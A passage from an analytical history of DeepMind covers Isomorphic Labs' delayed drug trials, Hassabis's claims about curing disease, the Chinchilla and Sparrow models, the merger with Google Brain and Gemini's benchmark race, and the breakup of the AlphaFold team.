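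Hassabis told a Davos panel that he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025, adding, "That's the plan", according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepMind’s Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* (2025). When he returned a year later with a new date, Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reported it as a delay. He was more cautious and less definite about starting a trial in an interview with Fortune at the same meeting, saying he hoped the company would "start going towards clinical trials" by the end of the year if the preclinical work succeeded.

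Quartz (2026) reports that Hassabis told Bloomberg in May 2026 that he "misspoke" in 2025 and had meant preclinical trials, which had since begun. He corrected the remark 16 months after making it, though people do confuse "clinical" and "preclinical". In the meantime, Murdoch told Nolan (2025) that the company's next milestone was "starting to put these things into human beings". Mugglehead also described the trials as late when it reported Jaderberg's remarks in April.

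The missed date is a reason to discount Hassabis's longer forecasts, because he had far more information about his own company's next step than about the future of medicine. Still, a delay of a year or two is ordinary in this industry, and Hassabis says the regulatory submissions are on track.

Insilico Medicine, a rival AI drug company, is well ahead by this measure. In September 2026 it dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if the trial goes well. Insilico had a head start. In 2021 Kahn listed it among dozens of AI start-ups already looking for drugs, many with early trials under way. Isomorphic may end up with better drugs for harder targets, but so far its strength in predicting protein structures has not brought its drugs to patients sooner.

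No regulator has yet approved a drug designed by AI. The closest may be zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment that the FDA is expected to rule on in early 2027. Researchers at Nimbus discovered it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulations, and people disagree about whether that makes it an AI drug. Other AI candidates have failed in Phase 1 or Phase 2 trials, as conventional candidates do.

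### The claim about all disease

While the first trial was slipping, Hassabis was making a much larger promise. He has worded it differently over the years.

| Date | Hassabis's words |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | "find cures for some of humanity's most devastating diseases" |
| April 2025 | "one day maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI" |
| May 2026, on the second funding round | "our mission to solve all disease" |
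| May 2026, at Google's developer conference | "the goal of one day solving all disease" |
| August 2026 | "help finally cure diseases like cancer" |
| November 2026 | "deliver tangible impact for patients" |

The April 2025 quotation comes from *60 Minutes*, as quoted by VentureBeat (2025). According to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, Hassabis also said in that interview that he believed the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. Headlines have often left out the hedges "one day maybe" and "within reach".

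Hassabis has not always repeated the deadline. In Nickson (2026), *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything*, the interviewer reminded him that he thought curing all disease within ten years was possible. He answered another part of the question without confirming or correcting the figure. The August wording, quoted in the blog post *Cure all disease* (2026), is more modest, and the November announcement of $5 billion in funding did not mention "all disease".

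Victoria Song, a reviewer at The Verge, said people invented the phrase "big, if true" for statements like the promise at the developer conference. A geneticist retiring from a drug company makes a sharper complaint in *We've promised to cure all disease for decades*. The geneticist's research centre spent ten years publishing genetic and clinical findings and never said it would cure or solve all disease.

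### Could it happen in a decade?

A decade from April 2025 ends in 2035. By the FDA's figures, the three phases of trials take from about two years to about seven, and the regulator then has to review the results. If Isomorphic began its first trial in 2027, a drug could therefore reach patients around 2030 at best, or around 2035 if the trials were slow. Curing *all* disease by 2035 would require a successful drug for every remaining illness to enter trials within the next few years, including illnesses whose causes nobody understands.

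Hassabis told Nickson that "the searching to find the needle in the haystack" takes all the time and much of the cost, while trials come as a final check. The FDA's figures do not support this. Suppose a drug takes ten years, four for finding the molecule and six for everything else. If AI made the search a thousand times faster, the four years would shrink to a day or two, but the drug would still take six years. The whole process would be only about 1.7 times as fast. In general, if a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the total speeds up by

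1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

and can never exceed 1 / (1 − p), however good the software becomes.

The best reply to this is that AI could also change the trials themselves. Better molecules would fail less often, so a company would need fewer attempts for each success. Murdoch hopes that researchers will eventually have "100% conviction" that a drug will work before they test it in people. A company with hundreds of good candidates could also run their trials at the same time. With an accurate simulation of a cell, or eventually of a patient, researchers might identify the people most likely to benefit, which would allow smaller trials with clearer results.

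How much this helps depends on which failures AI can prevent. At the rates in the table above, using the 27.5% midpoint for Phase 3, a drug has about a 6.4% chance of passing all three phases. If safer molecules raised the Phase 1 success rate from 70% to 90%, that chance would rise only to 8.2%. If better targets doubled the Phase 2 rate, it would rise to 12.7%. The larger gain depends on understanding disease, where Isomorphic has shown the least. In *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*, Dattani and Trefethen ask where new drugs might still get stuck, and quote Claus Wilke as saying, "We still can't predict much of anything in biology."

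The trials themselves can sometimes go faster. Companies tested the first Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year by overlapping the phases and recruiting tens of thousands of volunteers during an outbreak, when enough people caught the virus to show quickly whether the vaccines worked. But Alzheimer's disease progresses over years, so researchers have to wait to see whether a drug has slowed it. Doctors also need time to discover rare or delayed side effects, and faster computers do not make these appear sooner.

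Hassabis's claim is more plausible if "solving" a disease means being able to design a promising drug for it on request. Murdoch describes a system like this, in which a researcher names a disease, clicks a button and "out pops the design for a drug". Hassabis expects AGI around 2030, which would leave about five years to build such a system by his deadline. AI has also advanced faster recently than most experts expected. But patients will hear "cure" as a promise that they will get better, and even a perfect design in 2034 would leave little time to show that the drug works.

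### What the split did to the mission

Moving drug discovery to a separate company protected it from competition inside Google. Investors gave Isomorphic $7.7 billion to design drugs, and Google's managers cannot simply reassign its chemists to work on a chatbot. Hassabis also says it has "very secure compute pipelines", which matters because AI companies are competing for the same chips. DeepMind's earlier medical projects had no comparable protection.

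Nickson asked Hassabis whether he still believed that the commercial success of generative AI was hampering efforts to cure disease. Hassabis said it was not, though he would like to see more scientific and medical work. He said that chatbots and assistants earn the money that pays for science, and that some of the technology behind them also helps scientists. This is a reasonable defence of the lab's finances, but it leaves open how much of the money and computing power will go to the scientists.

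This protection made the work less open. Kahn warned in 2021 that academics might lose access to future discoveries, and the later restrictions on AlphaFold 3 partly confirmed his warning. IsoDDE is even more closed. Isomorphic has published the system's scores, but outside scientists cannot run it or build on it as they could with AlphaFold 2.

Isomorphic's drugs will presumably be patented, like most new medicines. A patent makes an invention public but lets the owner stop others from selling it, usually for 20 years from the application. Without exclusive sales, few investors would pay for trials that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and usually fail. DeepMind could give away protein structures because each one cost almost nothing to predict, but a Phase 3 trial costs too much to give away. The case for keeping the software secret is weaker, since other researchers could use it on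 diseases that Isomorphic has no plans to treat.

A commercial company also has to choose diseases that someone will pay to treat. Isomorphic began with cancer and immune disorders, which have many patients and high drug prices, although Hassabis says it will eventually cover every field of medicine. A disease that affects only a few hundred people, or mostly very poor people, may remain a bad investment even if AI makes a drug for it cheap to design.

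Hassabis has said that separating Isomorphic from Alphabet altogether is "definitely one of the options". Separation would give the company the independence he once wanted for DeepMind, but outside shareholders would have more say over which diseases it tries to cure.

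## ChatGPT, the merger with Google Brain and the turn to Gemini

Isomorphic Labs had its own investors and could keep its chemists working on drugs. The researchers who stayed at DeepMind depended on Google, whose priorities changed after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. DeepMind had already built strong language models, but the public could not use any of them.

### DeepMind's language models before ChatGPT

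DeepMind described its first very large language model, Gopher, in December 2021. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. Developers at the time were making models much larger without training them on much more text.

DeepMind's researchers wanted to know if this was a good use of computing power. A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a language model is

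C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For the same C, a lab can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. The researchers trained more than 400 models and concluded that N and D should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Gopher had learned from about one token per parameter.

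To test this conclusion, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with Gopher's 300 billion. By the formula, training the two models took similar amounts of compute, about 5.9 × 10^23 calculations for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher. Chinchilla scored about 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 60% for Gopher. It also needed less compute to run.

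DeepMind published the finding in March 2022, so any competitor could learn how to get a better model for the same money. Hassabis later said that the lab's internal ethics board had discussed whether to release it, and that DeepMind went ahead partly because other people already knew.

In September 2022 DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot based on Chinchilla. People compared its answers and tried to make it break 23 rules, such as one against threats, and the researchers used their judgements as rewards for reinforcement learning. Sparrow could also search Google and quote what it found. Raters judged 78% of its answers to factual questions both plausible and supported by evidence, but it broke a rule in 8% of conversations in which people tried to trick it. The Independent reported in early 2023 that Sparrow could cite its sources, which ChatGPT could not, and that Hassabis was considering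 a private trial that year, but Sparrow never became a public product.

### Why DeepMind had no chatbot

The founders had expected intelligence to come from agents that learn by acting, as DQN and AlphaGo did. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis called the success of transformers with language "probably the only surprise to me" in 15 years of AI science. He had not expected a program to learn language from the internet without acting in a real or simulated world. He now suspects that text contains more information about the world than linguists thought, and that human raters add a little more when they approve or reject a model's answers.

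Hassabis's taste in science also played a part. In February 2023 he told the Swiss newspaper NZZ that he was rather disappointed by how inelegant the solution to language was, because it relied on the brute force of more computing power and data. Fulterer (2023) reports in *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis* that Hassabis still planned to build on it because it gave the best results. According to the LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work more harshly, as "all brute force and no intelligence".

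This preference probably explains why DeepMind took until the end of 2021 to produce a model on the scale of GPT-3, but it does not explain why the lab had no chatbot on the market in 2022, when it had Chinchilla and Sparrow.

Caution explains more of that. Language models sometimes "hallucinate", or state false things with confidence. Hassabis told Fulterer that this matters little in a chatbot meant for entertainment but a great deal in one that gives medical advice. He also said that nobody can test a learning system completely. Other labs were cautious too. According to the LessWrong review, Anthropic had built a similar chatbot but held it back, and OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch.

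*AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) summarises a Guardian interview in which Hassabis said that nobody, including OpenAI, had fully understood how useful people would find such systems. He drew the lesson that "you can be a bit too close to your own technology". A lab that expects few benefits from a product has little reason to accept its risks, so some of what looks like caution may have been a failure to see the demand.

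DeepMind was also far removed from Google's customers. Google ran it as a separate company and kept another AI team, Google Brain, in-house, according to The Verge's *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*. Sifted quotes a description of DeepMind's "early premise" as research rather than making money. But Google Brain worked closely with Google's product teams, and it had not opened its conversational model, LaMDA, to the general public either. Distance from products therefore cannot have been the main obstacle to a public release.

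The most likely reason DeepMind had no chatbot in 2022, on this evidence, is that it was cautious and expected little demand. Google also had a commercial reason to be cautious. People use a search engine because they trust its results, so false answers could harm Google's business far more than a start-up's.

### From the "code red" to the merger

Google declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release because it feared for its search business, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). In February 2023 it announced Bard, a chatbot that used Google Brain's technology. An advertisement showed Bard making a false claim about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

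Five months after ChatGPT appeared, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". He said OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had by then put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing.

On 20 April 2023 Pichai announced that DeepMind and Google Brain would become one unit, Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist. Pichai's message said the first project Dean would lead was "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models". These models, which became Gemini, handle images, sound and video as well as text. Google Research, which had included Google Brain, kept its work on health, climate and quantum computing under James Manyika.

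In his message to staff, published by Google DeepMind (2023), Hassabis still promised to advance science and help solve "the biggest challenges facing humanity", but he told them to expect greater speed, simpler decisions and closer work with Google's product teams. A new scientific board led by Kavukcuoglu would oversee the direction of research.

Hassabis later gave a more practical reason, telling Fortune that even Google did not have enough computing power for two "frontier projects" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). By DeepMind's own formula, with 20 tokens per parameter, D equals 20N and training takes 120N² operations. If two teams each had half of Google's computers, each could therefore train a model about 29% smaller than the one they could train together, on about 29% less text. This would be a moderate handicap,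 but it would matter in a contest with small margins. Google would also have paid two groups of scarce experts to do much the same work.

The day before the merger, Bloomberg reported that the rush to release products had demoralised some workers and that Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up (cited in Fortune, 2023). The caution that had kept DeepMind from releasing Sparrow depended heavily on competitors being cautious too.

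Two years later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, without the safety report known as a model card. According to Fortune (2025), it still had not published one by 9 April 2025, although it and other companies had promised governments such reports. OpenAI had also been late with a report, and Meta was criticized for publishing one with little detail. When a model is released before its safety report, outsiders cannot check the safety tests while the first users try the model, though the developer may still have run them.

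### Two labs with different habits

The merger joined groups with different purposes. According to Google DeepMind's website, Google Brain began at X, Google's division for ambitious experiments, to explore how AI could transform the company's products. Its researchers created software that engineers across Google still use, and their methods helped translate text, rank search results and place advertisements. DeepMind's researchers had been working towards AGI, and their leaders judged them mainly on scientific results.

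The Information reported in 2023 that the two groups had "distinct cultures and code" and were trying to reconcile their differences over matters such as remote work. Different code is a serious practical obstacle because engineers cannot simply combine programs written with different tools. Schein would have expected a deeper difficulty, since each group had succeeded for years with its own assumptions about what good work was.

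The merger was still causing friction the following year. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger* summarises accounts from insiders who told The Information that Hassabis was unhappy with the merger and with Google's focus on commercial AI, and had considered leaving before the two groups combined. He reportedly made organisational changes to restore the importance of pure research. These claims are anonymous, and Hassabis has since praised the merger in public. According to The Next Web, he told a podcast in April 2026 that it had given the lab computing power on a scale it had previously lacked, and that he spoke to Pichai "every day".

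The job changed for many researchers. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), a former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Hassabis described a return to Google's old "shipping culture", which meant releasing products quickly and taking "calculated risks". Google co-founder Sergey Brin came out of retirement and worked on Gemini as a programmer. In a February 2025 memo, he told staff that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" of productivity, and another engineer told Nolan they had worked such weeks "for quite a long time". DeepMind had been willing to accept months without progress, which had helped the AlphaFold team, but this was hard to reconcile with a release schedule.

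### How much of the lab works on Gemini

No public figures show how Google DeepMind divides its money, staff or computing power between Gemini and science. Indirect evidence suggests a large shift towards Gemini, but isn't enough to measure it.

The Information reported that hundreds of people were working on the first Gemini models within months of the merger. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 credits more than 3,000 contributors, whereas the AlphaFold 2 paper had 34 authors. The comparison is rough because the Gemini list includes people from other parts of Google, and many of them may have contributed only briefly.

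The lab's accounts are less useful than they were during the talks about independence. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 gives a single turnover figure for research and development services to other Alphabet companies, and the directors' review does not separate work on Gemini from work on science.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover from other Alphabet companies | £1,527 million | £1,325 million |
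| Administrative expenses | £1,391 million | £1,114 million |
| Profit | £113 million | £174 million |
| Academic donations and sponsorships | £14.4 million | £3.9 million |

The fall in turnover does not mean that Google spent less on AI, because Alphabet decides what its companies charge one another, and other Alphabet companies now employ the staff who work for DeepMind's British company. The directors also wrote that the merger had "no impact on the operations of the company", which may be correct for this legal entity but does not describe what its researchers were doing. The 73% drop in academic donations and sponsorships suggests less generosity to universities, though one year's change in a small budget is weak evidence of the lab's priorities.

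Alphabet spent far more on equipment and buildings, $91.4 billion in 2025. That total covers data centres for search, YouTube and cloud customers as well as AI research, so the scientists' share cannot be worked out from it either.

Scientific work continued at Google DeepMind after the turn to Gemini. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, compared the skills of people who joined the lab in the year to August 2026 with those of people who left. It found that the mix of skills had shifted toward machine learning for science and away from large language models. The figures do not show the size of each group, and they exclude scientists whom managers moved to Gemini within the lab.

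### New limits on publishing and on leaving

The lab's scientific reputation rested on publication. In 2022 DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to an analysis by the search start-up Zeta Alpha, reported by Sifted. But around the time of ChatGPT's release, Hassabis warned of "freeloaders", including nation states, who read other people's research and contributed none of their own, and suggested that the AI industry might soon have to publish less freely.

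In February 2025 Hassabis could still say that Google had published "almost all of our innovations", including the transformer and AlphaGo. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports that he said openness had sped up progress but worried that criminals and others could use general-purpose AI to do harm.

Less than two months later, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made publishing harder. Seven current and former scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan adds that the lab had introduced a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers it considered strategically sensitive.

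Researchers also gave examples of work the lab had held back. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* lists studies in which Google's models performed poorly and others that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. A lab may have a good reason to delay disclosing a security flaw until the developer has fixed it, but that would not justify hiding a disappointing score for Google's own model. Readers would get a misleading picture of AI if companies published only the results that suited them.

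DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. It had a reasonable case for some restrictions, because Google Brain had published the transformer and OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT, which threatened Google's main business.

The head of Iris.ai, a European AI start-up, warned that the new rules would stifle innovation. Scientists also risked losing credit for their work. Six months is a short delay in biology, but in AI a competitor may publish the same idea first. If Stern's study of job offers applies to AI researchers, a lab that restricts publication has to pay them more.

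Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki, links the lab's weaker recruitment to its tighter publishing rules. In the second quarter of 2023, about 12 researchers and engineers joined for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, only about two did. But rivals were also offering very large pay packages in those years, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the rules.

DeepMind also made it harder for some British staff to take their knowledge elsewhere, using non-compete clauses that stopped them from joining a rival for a fixed time after they resigned. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* reports that the ban could last months for people on projects such as Gemini, and a year for some senior researchers. The company kept paying them during this "garden leave".

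The clause gives researchers a year's salary for no work, but few companies want to hire someone who cannot start for a year. "That's forever in AI", one former employee told Business Insider. By the time researchers can start a new job, their most valuable knowledge may be out of date, which for Google is the purpose of the clause. Google said it used such clauses selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

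California does not enforce most non-competes, so colleagues in Mountain View doing the same work could join a competitor almost immediately. Hassabis had kept the lab in London partly because it faced little competition for recruits there. The location now also gave Google a legal way to retain employees, which it did not have in California.

### Gemini's rise in the rankings

Google's models took about two years to go from imitating ChatGPT to leading the best-known public ranking with a wide margin.

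| Date | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google reports 90.0% on MMLU, above GPT-4's published 86.4% |
| August 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, test version | Google's first time at the top of LMArena |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | First on LMArena by about 40 points |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | First on LMArena with 1501 points |

For the first of these results, Google chose a comparison that favoured Gemini. Gemini scored 90.0% using a method that had it work through each question up to 32 times and checked whether its answers agreed. GPT-4 scored 86.4% with a single attempt at each question after five sample questions. When Google tested Gemini in that simpler way, it scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. Google published both Gemini scores in its technical report but advertised the higher one.

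LMArena's blind votes are harder for a company to present selectively. The site's points work like chess ratings. If one model leads another by *d* points, the chance that a voter prefers its answer, leaving ties aside, is about

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 40 points therefore means winning about 56% of the votes. Gemini 3 Pro was only 18 points ahead of Grok 4.1, which Elon Musk's xAI had released the day before, so voters would prefer Gemini about 53% of the time. Most users would barely notice that difference in everyday questions.

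Gemini 3 also did well on tests of reasoning and coding, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised it, according to CMSWire. Gemini 3 led a general ranking, but within a week of its release Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 overtook it on a prominent test of software engineering. The following month OpenAI declared its own "code red".

A top score can still be valuable to a company. Customers who cannot test every model use rankings to decide which to try, researchers like to work for the leader, and investors treat a high position as evidence that enormous spending on computers is producing results. Fortune (2025) reports that Google's new AI software and its deals had reassured investors that it would not easily lose to OpenAI. It also reports that Google's cloud business was growing and that other companies were showing more interest in its chips.

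Alphabet's shares rose by about 65% in 2025. Lichtenberg probably overstates the models' role in attributing this to Gemini 3 and Nano Banana, a popular image generator. Gemini 3 came out in mid-November, after most of the rise. Before its release, a judge had declined to break up Google in a September competition ruling, and Anthropic had agreed to use far more of Google's chips.

The Gemini app also gained users mainly for reasons other than rankings. It already had 650 million monthly users in October 2025, and about 750 million at the end of the year. Many had come for Nano Banana, and Google could promote the app to people who already used its search engine and phones.

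Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning on model quality is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic but not for Google, which also has its own applications, cloud business and chips. Google could therefore have tolerated second or third place for longer than its rivals. But a chatbot that replaced web searches would threaten Google's largest source of income, so the company could not ignore the contest altogether.

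A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 Google was so concerned with protecting search and beating OpenAI at chat that it neglected coding, a weakness that contributed to delays in 2026.

### Hassabis's regret

In August 2025, three months before Gemini 3 was released, Hassabis told the Guardian that he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and use it for more projects like AlphaFold, perhaps even to cure cancer. He explained this view most fully at Stanford the following year, saying that if he had "a magic wand" he would have built AGI at an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund and share. The best researchers would have criticised one another's ideas there and tried to understand each step before taking the next.

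He accepted that AGI might then arrive ten years later. But he argued that people would benefit before then, because researchers could meanwhile turn parts of the technology into specialised systems for science and medicine. In his view, DeepMind was already doing this with AlphaFold when chatbots made general-purpose AI commercially valuable and started a "ferocious" competition.

There is good evidence that Hassabis held this preference before he fell behind. Mallaby reports that he had long imagined a group of elite scientists working on safe AI in a secluded research centre. That plan differs from CERN in an important way, because governments run CERN jointly, while Hassabis seems to have pictured himself at or near the head of his project.

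He explains his decision to compete as a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose Google and OpenAI would both prefer to test their systems for longer. If OpenAI waits, Google can gain users by releasing first, and if OpenAI releases, Google loses users by waiting. OpenAI faces the same choice, so both release early and end up worse off than if they had both waited, even if their leaders sincerely regret the race.

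The explanation is less convincing for the period before ChatGPT. Google already dominated search, so a long wait for chatbots would have served its commercial interests as well as its ethical concerns. OpenAI had no such business to protect and much more to gain from an early release. DeepMind also made the race easier to enter by publishing the Chinchilla result, even though its ethics board had considered the danger.

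Hassabis could have refused to lead the merged lab. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* points out that only a few companies have the computing power that AGI would require, which gave Google considerable leverage over him. If he had left, Google would almost certainly have built Gemini under someone else, and he would have lost his influence over its safety and the lab's scientific work. This is a reasonable defence of staying, but it does not explain how much he seems to have enjoyed winning. In February 2026 he told Fortune that Google had "really got into our groove" and was rediscovering its "golden era".

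Mallaby told Axios that the "classic criticism" of Hassabis is that he is so consumed with winning the race that it "distorts DeepMind's mission". He added that such behaviour is typical of successful founders. Mallaby was surprised by how effectively Hassabis and Google fought back, and thinks people had overlooked how competitive Hassabis, who once sold video games, could be.

A defender of Gemini could reply that it does not distort the founding plan, which put general intelligence first. A general model that can write, program and reason about images is much closer to that goal than AlphaFold was. On this view, the years of specialised science were the departure from the plan. Hassabis partly agrees, since he told the Stanford audience that the "broad arcs" of the plan had gone "unbelievably well".

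But the plan he describes at Stanford differs somewhat from the plan of 2010, which had two steps in order. In the CERN version, scientists use specialised systems throughout a slower approach to AGI. His regret makes sense only under the CERN version. If AGI is the best tool for curing disease, many people could die because of a ten-year delay, and specialised systems would have to save enough people in the meantime to make up for it. Assuming they would is a large assumption, because AlphaFold has not yet led to an approved medicine. Safety is the stronger argument for delay, because extra years of testing would be worth a great deal if they prevented a catastrophe.

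Chatbots are also probably not the main reason there are so few AlphaFolds. Hassabis said at Stanford that there should be 20. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors, so 20 teams of that size would need 680 people, less than a quarter of the number who contributed to Gemini 2.5. Google could also have repeated AlphaFold 2's final training many times without noticeably delaying a Gemini model. Experienced research leaders are harder to find than staff or computing power, and so are problems with decades of public data and a reliable independent test. Google could have paid for many more scientific projects while it competed with OpenAI, but more money would not have guaranteed that they worked as well as AlphaFold.

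## The end of the AlphaFold team and Hassabis's departure as chief executive

By the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team, its only team to have solved such a large scientific problem. John Jumper, the team's former leader, was leaving for a competitor. A week after the Financial Times reported the break-up, Hassabis announced that he would step down as chief executive.

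### The sequence of events

The change at the top began more than a year earlier, in June 2025, when Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, the new title of chief AI architect and asked him to lead AI product development across Google. Kavukcuoglu also became a senior vice-president who reported directly to Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*. He remained a deputy to Hassabis, who also reported to Pichai.

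In early 2026 the lab's most urgent problem was programming. Google's researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better than theirs, so the lab formed a team under Sebastian Borgeaud, who had previously run pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a Gemini model. The team worked on long tasks such as writing new software from scratch. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* reports that Brin and Kavukcuoglu were directly involved. Jumper and Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold researcher, moved that year to a group called Code Strike, which appears to be the same team.

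In June Google lost two of its best-known researchers within two days. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini and co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer, left for OpenAI. Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him back from a start-up less than two years earlier. Jumper then announced that he was leaving for Anthropic after nearly nine years. He wrote that Hassabis had taken "a real chance" by letting him lead the AlphaFold team six months after his doctorate, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also chose Anthropic.

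At the end of July, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Over the previous year, the lab had moved most of the AlphaFold papers' authors to other work, and nearly a quarter of the full-time authors had left the company. DeepMind confirmed the moves. AlphaFold's public database and prediction server stayed online, despite the title of Moon's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (2026).

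On 5 August Pichai and Hassabis told employees that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and would continue to lead Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu would run Google DeepMind and report to Pichai. Jeff Dean's departure became public within minutes. He was starting Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, and Alphabet is a founding investor.

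### Where the AlphaFold researchers went

People who followed the AlphaFold project disagree about what its end meant. John Moult and Debora Marks, the biologists Scientific American interviewed, thought the team had simply finished its job.

The lab's history supports them, since DeepMind had long formed temporary teams around a goal and moved on from Go once AlphaGo had won. A DeepMind spokesperson also told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. That would place them before the summer of 2025, when Google was still at or near the top of the rankings and had no crisis over coding. The Financial Times reported that most of them happened within the past year, and nobody outside the company can resolve the discrepancy without a list of names and dates.

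If a quarter of the authors had left at a steady rate over the five years after the AlphaFold 2 paper, the lab would have lost less than 6% of them a year, which few technology companies would consider a crisis. The loss of Jumper, Adler and Pritzel within weeks is more serious. A colleague described the three to the Financial Times as "instrumental, important, core members" of the company.

The researchers were free to move because they had finished the job, but this does not explain where they went. Moult himself said that related problems remain open, and a lab that cared only about biology could have kept the team together to work on them.

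Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the lab's scientific work, gave the Financial Times a different reason. He said the strategy for nine years had been "to focus on grand challenges", with a concrete goal for every project, but now "the strategy has evolved". The lab would build systems on top of Gemini that could assist scientists in many fields and eventually automate parts of their work. DeepMind said the moves reflected its changing scientific priorities, according to *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), 凤凰网科技's Chinese summary of the newspaper's report.

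The summaries differ on how far general systems have replaced teams devoted to single problems. The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* describes the general systems as coming "instead of one team per problem", while The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* says the lab is "also" building them. The reassignments favour The Decoder's version, because AlphaFold's authors moved not only to Gemini projects but also to specific scientific fields, including enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, and some joined Isomorphic Labs to work on drugs.

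Many reporters concluded that DeepMind was putting Gemini ahead of science. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* repeats the Financial Times's view that the rise of large language models had caused a major shift in the lab's scientific strategy. The Next Web was harsher, writing that the lab "most defined by deep science" was reorganising around the same race as everyone else.

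Jumper's and Adler's transfers are the best evidence for this. Google formed Code Strike to catch up with competitors at programming, and staffed it partly with people who had spent years on proteins. They may have volunteered. Better programming would also help an AI system do research, since much of modern science is writing and running code. But the team's stated purpose was commercial, and both men left the company within months.

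Neither Jumper nor Anthropic has said what he will do there. He may have left to return to science, since Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a tiny biotechnology start-up, for $400 million in stock in April and launched Claude Science, a product for biologists, this year. Money is just as plausible a motive. One DeepMind employee told Nolan that there was "a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs", whose shares could make researchers rich once the companies went public.

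No one has published how many AlphaFold authors went to each destination, which would help settle the argument more than any quotation. The available evidence suggests that two separate things happened. The lab wound down a team that had met its goal and sent many of its members to other scientific work, much as it had done after Go. Some months later, it fell behind in coding and used two of its most accomplished scientists to catch up. Zeki Data found that the lab's hiring had tilted towards science, which also makes a general retreat from science less likely, though the finding doesn't cover transfers inside the company.

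### The case for general scientific systems

Kohli's change of strategy could be right even if Google adopted it partly for commercial reasons. A team of up to 20 people spent more than four years on AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of molecules. An assistant that works in every field would spread the same effort much more widely, which is close to the founding plan.

The clearest comparison is in mathematics, where DeepMind tried both specialised and general systems on the same competition. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it entered two specialised programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. They solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal standard, but people first had to translate the questions into a formal language, and one solution took three days. In 2025 a version of Gemini, a general system, solved five of six in ordinary English within the normal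 time limit. The general system did better with less help, although the comparison is rough because the problems change every year.

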